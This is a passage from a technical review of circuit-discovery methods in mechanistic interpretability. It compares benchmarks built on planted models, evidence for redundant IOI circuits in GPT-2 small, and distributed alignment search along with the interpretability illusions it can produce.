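The first test compared weights. For the frac_prevs task, they made a histogram of the output weights of each network's first MLP layer and measured the difference between the histograms by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The second test compared behaviour under search. They ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, replaced every node it rejected with its average activation, and recorded the remaining accuracy. They then correlated each network's series of accuracies with that of its natural twin.

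| Network | Distance of weights from natural twin | Correlation with natural twin |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled (Tracr) | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The SIIT models were meant to be more realistic than Tracr's compiled models, and they are much closer to natural models. They are also harder to search. ACDC ranked the nodes of compiled models at least as well as those of SIIT models in almost all cases.

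Neither test shows where a network stores its variables. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would leave its histogram unchanged but destroy the circuit. The correlations cover only five tasks, and accuracy tends to fall in any network as ACDC rejects more of it, so even the compiled models reach a correlation of 0.57. The SIIT models in this comparison also had the same architecture as the compiled models, without InterpBench's extra heads.

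The last row of the table matters more for planting. IIT produced models slightly closer to natural ones on both measures than SIIT did. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because IIT lets spare components take part in the computation, but they consider the differences too small for firm claims. If the differences are real, SIIT's strictness loss, which makes the answer key reliable, also moves the network slightly away from what ordinary training produces.

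### Failures that may not carry over

The third premise is that planted models are easier in every respect that matters, but they may be harder for methods that use gradients. When Gupta and colleagues looked into the poor results of plain EAP and SP, they found that the SIIT models had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until both accuracies reached 100%. ACDC measures the effect of real swaps and does not use gradients.

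Small gradients affect AUROC only when they shrink some edges' scores more than others, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and its weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between their attention scores. On the original input z is 10 and the weight is 0.99995. On the other input z is −10 and the weight is 0.00005, so a real swap changes the weight by almost exactly 1. EAP multiplies the change in z, 20, by the slope at z = 10, 0.000045, and gets 0.0009. An unimportant edge with a true effect of 0.01 and an ordinary slope would rank above it. Averaging the slope over ten evenly spaced steps between 10 and −10 gives an estimate of 1.00, because it includes steps near z = 0, where the weight changes fastest.

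This would explain why EAP-IG did well on the same models. It explains less about SP, because edgewise SP also learns by gradient descent and came a close third. The account remains a conjecture based on manual inspection, but Geng and colleagues report results that fit it. They had each method return circuits of the same size as the planted one and measured how often these gave the full model's answer on new prompts. On two of their ten planted models, EAP's circuits averaged 26% and 59%, while EAP-IG's reached 100% on both and the planted circuits reached 100% and 99.9%. EAP did not fall this far behind on the four natural tasks, where its circuits stayed within nine percentage points of the published ones.

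Mueller and colleagues trained a planted IOI model and tested exact edge patching on it, which swaps every edge and measures the effect that EAP only estimates. Exact patching scored an AUROC of 0.28, below random scores (0.44) and far below EAP (0.73), although it was the best method they tried on the natural IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They suggest that it suffered from having fewer examples, since it is slow to run, and from testing each edge separately. Having fewer examples can be only part of the reason, because noise pulls a score towards 0.5 and not below it. This is a single model with a small circuit, so chance could have affected the score. Still, anyone who had used the planted model as a worst-case test would have rejected the method that did best on GPT-2 small. Rankings also shift among natural models. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), plain EAP finds a far more faithful IOI circuit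 than ACDC does.

A method can also score badly because the list of edges in the planted circuit is incomplete. SIIT swaps the whole output of a node, so it tests directly which nodes matter but only indirectly which edges between them do. Geng and colleagues found that running only the edges listed for a planted circuit can leave out part of its computation. To reproduce the original behaviour, they had to keep every outgoing edge of every planted node, which expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. InterpBench evaluates rankings of edges, so a method that reports one of the other 557 is counted as wrong even if the network uses that edge.

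Planted circuits also do not always pass the usual test of faithfulness. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average, the 14 classification models kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The frac_prevs model got no answers within 0.05 of the correct value and 84% within 0.25, which is a wide margin for fractions between 0 and 1. Training had replaced outside nodes one at a time with real activations, never all at once with averages. A method that looks for the most faithful circuit under mean ablation might therefore add nodes that the answer key excludes. The problem seems milder in models added to InterpBench later, whose training replaced random groups of outside nodes. In the ten of these that Geng and colleagues used, the planted circuits agreed with the full model on 97% to 100% of answers, though that test used resampled activations instead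 of averages.

So a failure on a planted model is a reason to find out what went wrong. If a method misses a head that clearly carries a variable, and neither saturated gradients nor the answer key explains the miss, the worst-case argument still largely applies. If the failure comes from a by-product of training to 100%, it may never recur on a natural model.

### What a pass is worth

The argument applies only to methods that fail on planted models, because a method can pass an easy test and fail a harder one. The planted models are easy because in 15 of the 16 main ones, every node inside the circuit has a larger effect than any node outside it. A researcher could identify the right nodes in those 15 by swapping each one separately and ranking them by effect. The same ranking would not reproduce the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where the effects of nodes inside and outside the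 circuit overlap.

Even a method that makes no swaps can do well on planted circuits. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) fit a sparse linear regression that predicts later activations from earlier ones, without interventions or gradients. On InterpBench, its circuits were about as close to the planted ones as those of EAP and EAP-IG, measured by the number of edges to add or remove. This is good news for anyone who wants methods that need little compute, but it also means that a good score is weak evidence that a method can separate cause from correlation in a network where many parts vary together.

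Passing such a benchmark is no evidence that a method can find variables distributed across components. SIIT trains against splitting a variable this way, so a benchmark built with it contains nothing like the ten heads that each write a tenth of V. A search that would miss all ten would lose no points on InterpBench. InterpBench also doesn't test whether a method can handle mixing within a component. The training allows such mixing, but the scoring only checks whether the method found the right head or MLP layer.

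Gupta and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their models are very small, and each runs one algorithm, whereas a language model handles many subtasks at once to predict the next token. The models have so few features that superposition would be of little use, so they did not test sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express activations as a large set of rarely active features. They warn that results on InterpBench may not represent larger models, but in the same paragraph they offer it as a worst-case analysis. The two statements are compatible if the warning applies only to methods that pass, but the collapse of plain EAP on two planted models suggests that some failures may not carry over to larger models either.

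## The case that natural models have no single place for a computation

A planted model has one correct circuit for a task because its training suppressed the alternatives. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that naturally trained language models have no single correct circuit. In GPT-2 small, they found two circuits that each solve the indirect object identification (IOI) task perfectly but share only 4.1% of their edges.

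Chen and colleagues reject what they call the *functional anisotropy hypothesis*, which holds that each ability of a language model comes from a single mechanism, or very nearly a single one, in a privileged part of the network. They argue that researchers assume this when they define a circuit as the one subgraph responsible for a behaviour, and when they score search methods. Tracr and InterpBench give higher scores to circuits that match a predefined answer, and MIB gives higher scores to circuits that do the task with few parts. Chen and colleagues think both kinds of score depend on there being one correct explanation.

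This criticism goes too far if it is aimed at the planted models themselves, since they do have one right answer. The assumption that a computation has a single place comes in when someone expects a method that does well on planted models to do well on a natural one. Finding several circuits in a natural model doesn't by itself refute that expectation. The variable may be distributed, with the network holding it in several places and each circuit following a route the network uses. Or the variable may not be distributed, and the search may use such a loose test that many subgraphs pass, including some that don't perform the computation when the whole network runs.

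### Backups and self-repair

The oldest evidence of redundancy comes from the IOI circuit. After Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, they identified the eight heads that then had the largest direct influence on the answer. Four of these backups closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one copies the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

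Wang and colleagues also allowed for redundancy in their standard for a good circuit. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one does. Each circuit alone is faithful, but a full explanation should include both. Their *completeness* criterion therefore requires the circuit and the full model to still perform alike after the same heads are removed from each. The IOI circuit met this standard for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but failed when a greedy search chose the heads, with a gap of up to 3.09 against an original logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues thus treated all of the task's routes as one circuit and found that theirs left some out. The circuit's reported size also varies, from 26 heads in the first version of the paper to 28 in the published abstract.

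They suspected that dropout had caused the backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they might need. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. At the middle layers, such changes restored about 70%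 of the lost logit.

Backups account for only part of that 70%. Late MLP layers in this model tend to lower the preferred answer's logit, and they lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer is removed. At layer 23 of 32, nearly the whole response came from these MLPs. This can look like repair even when the model has no second copy. If an attention layer adds 10 to a logit and a later MLP always subtracts 40% of what it receives, the net contribution is 6, so removing the attention layer lowers the logit by 6. Someone who knows only that the layer added 10 might conclude that a backup supplied the other 4.

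This kind of cancellation is routine in many newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers wrote in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. In OLMo 7B, whose training checkpoints are public, the pattern was missing after 5% of pretraining and had appeared by 21%. Changing how much one layer wrote changed how strongly the next layer corrected it. In these models, two layers jointly produce the value that later layers receive, and a swap at only one of them will be partly undone.

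These results are good evidence for distributed computation, because researchers observed the network or removed one part while the rest ran normally. But the results are coarse. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, not single heads. Patrawala and colleagues measured overall directions, not which variables the layers carry, and they found no systematic correction in GPT-2, the model used for most of the circuit claims that follow.

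### Several sheaves for one task

Chen and colleagues claim that several separate mechanisms for one task are active in the same model during normal operation, and that each can do the task alone. This is a stronger claim than that the model has backups.

Chen and colleagues call a subgraph a *sheaf* if it performs the task by itself while every edge outside it contributes zero. This test comes from *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024). Researchers normally replace everything outside a circuit with averages or swapped activations, but Yu and colleagues object that these still carry information. They report that well-known circuits fall to nearly random performance when everything else is zero. Wang and colleagues had avoided zeroing because of the noise it produced, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the circuit was failing a harder test. Yu and colleagues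 built a search method, DiscoGP, around that test.

DiscoGP gives every edge e an adjustable number l_e. A function σ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, which works roughly like the probability of keeping the edge. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts these numbers to minimize

L = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_completeness + λ_o · L_overlap

The fidelity term rewards the sheaf for giving the full model's answers. The sparsity term penalizes every edge it keeps. The completeness term runs the model on all the edges outside the sheaf and rewards answers at chance level. Chen and colleagues added the last term, which penalizes reuse of edges from a sheaf R that an earlier run has found:

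L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ₍e∈R₎ σ(l_e)

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model. Keeping an old edge now adds a penalty, so the search keeps one only if it improves the other terms by more than the penalty. Repeating the procedure yields a series of sheaves that differ as much as the other terms allow.

On IOI, an answer from either sheaf counts as correct if the right name gets a higher probability than the other name.

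| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the sheaf alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of everything outside it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sets share 96 of the 2,351 edges in either set, which gives the 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges in their graph, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%, which is about half the observed overlap.

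The sheaves' nodes overlap by 64.2%, but this is weak evidence for or against agreement, because each sheaf touches about 70% of all nodes and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

The same procedure found pairs on eight other tasks, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing" or filling in an argument name in the documentation of a Python function. Every sheaf reached at least 91% accuracy, and the overlaps ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%. Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times per task and measured mutual overlap, the number of edges found in all 20 sheaves divided by the number found in at least one. It was between 0.15% and 0.70% with the penalty, and still at most 1.03% without it, when only the random seeds differed. Results for a second small model, Pythia-160M, were similar, although its IOI sheaves reached only about 80%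 accuracy.

Mutual overlap falls with every added run unless the runs are identical, so a small value is not surprising. The number of edges shared by all runs is more informative. On IOI, 11 edges appeared in all 20 sheaves, even though the search penalized reusing edges. If the sheaves were independent random selections, practically no edge would appear in all of them. That number stayed at 11 from the sixteenth run to the twentieth. The 20 sheaves together covered 7,382 edges, while random sets of the same sizes would have covered about 14,300.

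### Three edges that all the sheaves need

These sheaves may not work independently of one another. Of sheaf B's 1,289 edges, 1,193 lie outside sheaf A, so when Chen and colleagues ran the model on everything outside A, they ran nearly all of B along with about 30,000 other edges. Accuracy was 46.2%, though B alone gets every answer right. Perhaps B cannot work without the 96 edges it shares with A, in which case the two are not separate mechanisms. Or perhaps B works only when the other 30,000 edges are removed, in which case it isn't an active mechanism in the normal model. Either explanation undercuts the claim that several independent mechanisms run side by side. The 46.2% accuracy is also partly a product of the search, because the completeness term trains the sheaf so that the model fails without it.

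Chen and colleagues' next experiment suggests that the sheaves depend on the edges they share. They kept only the 11 edges common to the 20 IOI sheaves, set everything else to zero, and got more than 90% of the answers right. They then tried the subsets of those 11 and found a sheaf of only three edges that scores 86.7%. These edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10 (head 10.7, counting from zero), then to the output. Deleting the three edges from the 20 sheaves cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, about chance. When they excluded these edges from the search, it found no sheaf above 80%.

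Twenty sheaves with a mutual overlap of 0.15% all depend on the same three edges. Overlap counts every edge equally, but 11 of the roughly 930 edges in a typical sheaf account for most of its performance. The other 900 or so may contribute the last few points or very little. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the common edges can be seen as "highly robust or essentially indispensable components" and the extra ones as possible noise.

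In their main text, however, they argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, and they give two reasons. One comes from deleting the edges in the otherwise intact model:

| Core edges deleted from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

This is the paper's best evidence for redundancy, because nearly the whole model is still running. It is also hard to explain, because the three edges lie one after another on a single path. The first cut already breaks that path, so a second should add little. The large added effect suggests that the edges also matter through other routes. The damaged model's accuracy of 31% is also well below chance, so it must still distinguish the names in order to pick the wrong one so often.

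Their other reason is that the core becomes unnecessary once they split the task by template. In half the prompts, the answer is the first of the two names, as in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to". In the other half, it is the second. For each half separately, the search found working sheaves that avoid all three edges and use less than 3.5% of the model. But within one template the answer is always in the same position, so a sheaf could get it right by always copying the name in that position, without detecting which name is repeated. Success on this easier task doesn't show that the core is unnecessary for IOI.

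### A head that normally works against the answer

Head 10.7 is an odd choice for the centre of an IOI mechanism, because in the full model it works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had classed it as a *negative name mover*, a head that attends to names as the name movers do but lowers the logit of the name it attends to. In the full model it attends mainly to "Mary", the right answer. When they replaced its direct contribution to the output with the one it makes on a prompt with other names, the margin in favour of "Mary" went up. They speculate that such heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

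The same head can produce the right answer in the sheaf even if it attends equally to every position. An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. The three-edge sheaf feeds only the values. Nothing that depends on the words reaches the queries and keys, so every position gets the same score, and the head should spread its attention evenly. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens. "John" occurs twice and gets 2/14 of the attention, while "Mary" gets 1/14. If the head lowers each name's logit by c times its share of attention, the logit for "John" falls by 2c/14 and the logit for "Mary" by c/14, which puts "Mary" ahead by c/14.

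If this is right, the sheaf simply pushes down whichever name occurs more often. Wang and colleagues' measurements support this. They fed the residual stream at a name, taken just after the first MLP layer, through the copying part of the negative name movers, and in 98% of cases that name was among the five tokens the heads suppressed most. But a rule that only counts names would do no better than chance when both names occur equally often. Wang and colleagues also wrote passages in which both names occur twice, because an extra sentence mentions Mary again before John hands over the milk. GPT-2 small still prefers the right name in about 77% of these.

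The head therefore lowers the right answer's score in the full model but produces that answer in the sheaf, where the rest of the network is silenced. A subgraph can evidently pass the isolation test by using a rule that the full model doesn't apply, so a sheaf's accuracy doesn't prove that the model solves the task that way. In the larger sheaves, the head's queries and keys also receive some input, so it may behave differently there.

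### How much the answer depends on the question

Other search methods also return varying circuits. ACDC tests a layer's heads in order of their index numbers, which is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled only that order, the circuits changed. With swapped activations instead of zeros, though, ACDC kept 174 edges in every run, about half of the average circuit's 353. Real redundancy could cause some of the variation. If two heads hold copies of one variable, ACDC can delete whichever it tests first without harm, but must then keep the other. The order would also affect whether ACDC keeps edges whose effects are close to the deletion threshold.

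The clearest evidence that the test matters comes from Edge Pruning, a search method that resembles DiscoGP but replaces the activations on dropped edges with activations from other prompts or with averages. Chen and colleagues ran it with two objectives. One rewards only the correct answer, and the other rewards matching the full model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average accuracy |
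|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Correct answer only | 0.064 | 98.65% |
| IOI | Full output distribution | 0.340 | 96.95% |
| Python documentation | Correct answer only | 0.109 | 99.75% |
| Python documentation | Full output distribution | 0.344 | 88.25% |

Chen and colleagues argue that the higher agreement is only apparent. They say that matching the whole distribution makes the search keep edges that serve general language ability, which will appear in every run without being part of the task's mechanism. That may be partly true. But agreement on IOI rises about fivefold when the search must reproduce more of what the model does. Many subgraphs can rank one name above another, and far fewer can reproduce all the probabilities. Much of the variety among sheaves therefore seems to come from a search objective that too many subgraphs can satisfy. An overlap of 0.34 still leaves plenty of disagreement,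 some of which may reflect real redundancy.

Running the overlap penalty on a planted model could show how much variety the method itself creates. If it returned several accurate sheaves with little overlap in a network known to have one circuit, low overlap in natural models would not be evidence that they are distributed.

### Counting circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why low-overlap circuits should exist, which resembles a puzzle about sums. Any ten whole numbers from 1 to 100 form 1,023 non-empty subsets, and no subset can add up to more than 1,000. There are more subsets than possible sums, so two different subsets must have the same sum.

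In the proof, edges take the place of numbers. Suppose that each edge changes the model's logits by a fixed amount, whatever the other edges do. Collecting edge e's effects on all relevant logits for all prompts gives one long list s_e with D entries, and a circuit C has the effect

effect of C ≈ Σ₍e∈C₎ s_e

Next, we divide the D-dimensional space of possible sums into boxes with sides of length δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than boxes, two circuits must land in the same box, and their logits then differ by at most δ. If the boxes are crowded enough, some pair of circuits in the same box must also share few edges. If the full model prefers its chosen answer by a margin of at least γ on every prompt, any circuit whose logits stay within less than γ/2 of the full model's will give the same answers.

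The counting argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, not that they agree with the full model. Both might be equally bad at the task, just as two subsets with equal sums need not add up to any particular target. Chen and colleagues assume closeness to the full model as a separate condition. Their formal theorem also assumes that two low-overlap sets of edges with matching effects exist, and the counting argument is meant to justify that assumption.

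The counting argument covers fewer prompts than it appears to. The proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP layer, which gives 12 × 13 = 156 edges in GPT-2 small and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. Each additional entry in the list at least doubles the number of boxes. With two names per prompt, the guarantee covers fewer than 78 prompts, even with the coarsest possible boxes. Effects on similar prompts may be strongly correlated, which would leave many boxes empty and help the argument, but the proof doesn't establish this. The larger graph in the experiments has many more subgraphs and would allow more prompts.

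The additivity assumption is harder to defend. It may hold for small changes to the full model, but a sheaf drops more than 95% of the edges. In the three-edge sheaf, for example, head 10.7 attends to the whole sentence instead of one name, so its contribution to the logits differs in kind from its contribution in the full model. The theorem makes it plausible that large networks contain many subgraphs with similar outputs, but it gives no reason to think the network uses each of them.

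### One task, several mechanisms

Splitting IOI by template also raised the possibility that a model uses different computations for prompts researchers group under one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

They began by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and *entity binding*. In entity binding, the prompt tells the model which object is in which box, for example a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG to find circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for each task separately and for an equal mixture of both. On their faithfulness scale, 1 means a circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every edge ablated.

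| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, while the single circuit from the mixture does well on both. The single circuit is largely a union of the other two: 28% of its edges appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Nobody could tell from the faithfulness score that two mechanisms were present.

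Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as by changing the number of people in an IOI sentence, putting it in the passive, or using letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others of the same kind, allowing for noise. Of the 136 pairs, 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant, 86 had only one that did, and 7 had none (4 in IOI and 3 in entity binding). In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item.

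The 7 pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. The 86 pairs that fail in only one direction are harder to interpret, since one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. To find such differences without labels, Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which edges mattered for each, then searched for a circuit in each group. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small, every group contained prompts from only one task. Among the 7 pairs, the resulting circuits clearly separated the two variants in 4 cases, while random groups separated them in 2. For the remaining pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

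These results count against the idea that each named task has one mechanism, but not against localization, because each mechanism might be confined to a few heads. Testing a search method on a planted model that runs one algorithm on all its inputs cannot show whether the method would separate several algorithms.

### One set of components, many tasks

Conversely, different tasks can produce nearly the same circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied addition, Boolean logic, IOI, copying a colour from the prompt, and two sets of science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the components with EAP-IG and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They then measured *consistency*, the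 share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, and *specificity*, how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's is.

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across a task's prompts. In the median case, 88.6% of a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. Ablating these components usually did more harm than ablating equally many random ones of the same types, with Boolean logic as the main exception. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

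This is because the circuits mostly consist of the same parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. One of the three shared attention heads mainly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which is common among attention heads and has no obvious link to any task. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. Ablating the addition components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, the ablation reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. This is evidence that whole components serve many purposes, but not that any one variable is spread over several components, because an MLP layer can hold the separate variables of many tasks.

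Their comparison of search methods, in contrast, measures the effect of the search. They repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which estimates a component's importance from a different backward signal. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did, though both methods showed much the same contrast between consistency and specificity.

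With single MLP neurons as the units, that contrast reversed. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered performance on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, but in the median case only 3.9% of a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. Different neurons might each handle some of the prompts, such as particular sums in addition, so this low reuse need not mean that the model holds several copies of a variable. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also used sparse autoencoder features as units. The resulting circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

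## The case that natural computation is localized in directions or neurons, not in heads

Li and Subramani's circuits became specific to their tasks once the units were single neurons or sparse autoencoder features instead of whole heads and MLP layers. Perhaps natural models do localize their variables, but in directions in activation space or small sets of neurons. Heads would then be the wrong units to swap or supervise. For example, if ten heads each write a tenth of V along the same direction of the residual stream, that direction carries V, although no single head does.

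### Learning the direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions. Let h be the vector of activations at a site and R an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. The researcher chooses the site, the high-level model and the number k of rotated coordinates that should carry V. Training then repeats five steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the activations h_b and h_s at the site.
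2. Multiply both vectors by R.
3. Replace the first k entries of R·h_b with the first k entries of R·h_s.
4. Multiply the result by R⁻¹, put it back at the site and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's output after the matching swap, and adjust R to reduce the error.

With P as the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activation is

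h_new = R⁻¹ [ P·R·h_s + (I − P)·R·h_b ]

DAS uses the same loss as interchange intervention training (IIT), but it freezes the network's weights and learns the alignment, whereas IIT fixes the alignment and trains the weights. Researchers can therefore use DAS on a natural model without altering it. If R is the identity matrix, DAS reduces to swapping individual neurons, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out.

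Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a version of the puzzle with two pairs of shapes, using random vectors in place of the shapes. They trained a three-layer network to solve the task perfectly and tested whether its first layer carries the two intermediate variables, one for each pair. They also looked for the variables in neurons, both by trying groups of adjacent neurons one after another and by taking the neurons closest to the directions DAS had learned. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the first layer, where chance is about 0.50.

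| Variables in the high-level model | DAS | Best group of adjacent neurons | Neurons closest to the DAS directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network's neurons form a privileged basis, yet the two variables did not line up with them. In the first row, the neurons closest to the DAS directions scored 13 points higher than those found by the search over neurons, so that search was not exhaustive. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a search that adds one neuron at a time, and neurons again usually gave the lowest IIA. In a layer of 16 neurons, only two dimensions per variable were enough for an IIA of 0.97.

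Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the left equality to try to separate out the identity of the first object. The IIA was 0.51, so the layer seems to represent the relation between the two objects and not the objects themselves.

In a similar check on BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another, layer 9 gave an IIA of 1.00 for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". This time the second rotation did split the subspace into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace held the two words, and swapping both together has the same effect as swapping the relation between them. Even a perfect IIA therefore doesn't prove that the network has already computed V at the site.

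The original method requires the researcher to fix k in advance. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made k trainable as well and called the result Boundless DAS. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to answer "yes" if the amount fell within the range. It was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that would solve the task.

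| Variable that the algorithm computes first | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount exceeds the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it exceeds the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms are 0.36 to 0.40 above the random baseline, and the other two only 0.10 to 0.12. The learned subspace also worked in settings it had not been trained on. A rotation learned for the range $5.49 to $8.49 reached an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51. The two-variable alignment stayed at 0.83 both when Wu and colleagues put unrelated text before the instruction and when they changed the answers from yes and no to true and false. In a randomly initialized network of the same size, DAS reached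 at most 0.69, about what a constant answer would get, and fell to 0 in every transfer test.

Each variable needed 5% to 10% of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions, which is about 200 to 400 dimensions for a yes-or-no question. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), Boundless DAS selected far larger subspaces for the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems, with 52% of the dimensions in one checkpoint and 51% in another. A swap that replaces half of the vector hardly narrows down where the carry is.

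### Swaps that open an unused path

A direction can change the output in the right way even if the network never uses it to carry the variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units, and only the second and third affect the output:

h₁ = x  h₂ = 0  h₃ = x  output = 2·h₂ + h₃

In ordinary runs, h₃ does all the work. Nothing reads h₁, and h₂ is always zero, although it would have a strong effect if it changed. Now take 1 as the base and 5 as the source:

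| Swap | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The third unit | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap produces the same output as the second without changing h₃, the unit that carries the signal. Because the source and the base differ in h₁, the swap moves the activations along the combined direction, which pushes h₂ away from zero. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant. A search that rewards only correct outputs does not favor h₃ over the combination.

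Transformers have plenty of room for such combinations. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect downstream. Makelov and colleagues studied the indirect object identification (IOI) task, focusing on the variable that records whether the repeated name came first or second. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write this variable at the last token, and the name movers in later layers read it. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

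Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the neurons of that MLP and on the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the model's margin for the right name each swap removed. On average, the model favors neither name at 100% and prefers the other name above 100%, as it should after a successful swap. They then removed the disconnected part of each learned direction and repeated the swap.

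| What they swapped | Share of the margin removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction DAS learned in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction DAS learned in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

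Swapping one direction in the MLP removes nearly half the margin, even though swapping every neuron in the layer removes none. Most of the effect also disappears when the swap leaves out the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the search can find an effective direction even in an MLP that has learned nothing.

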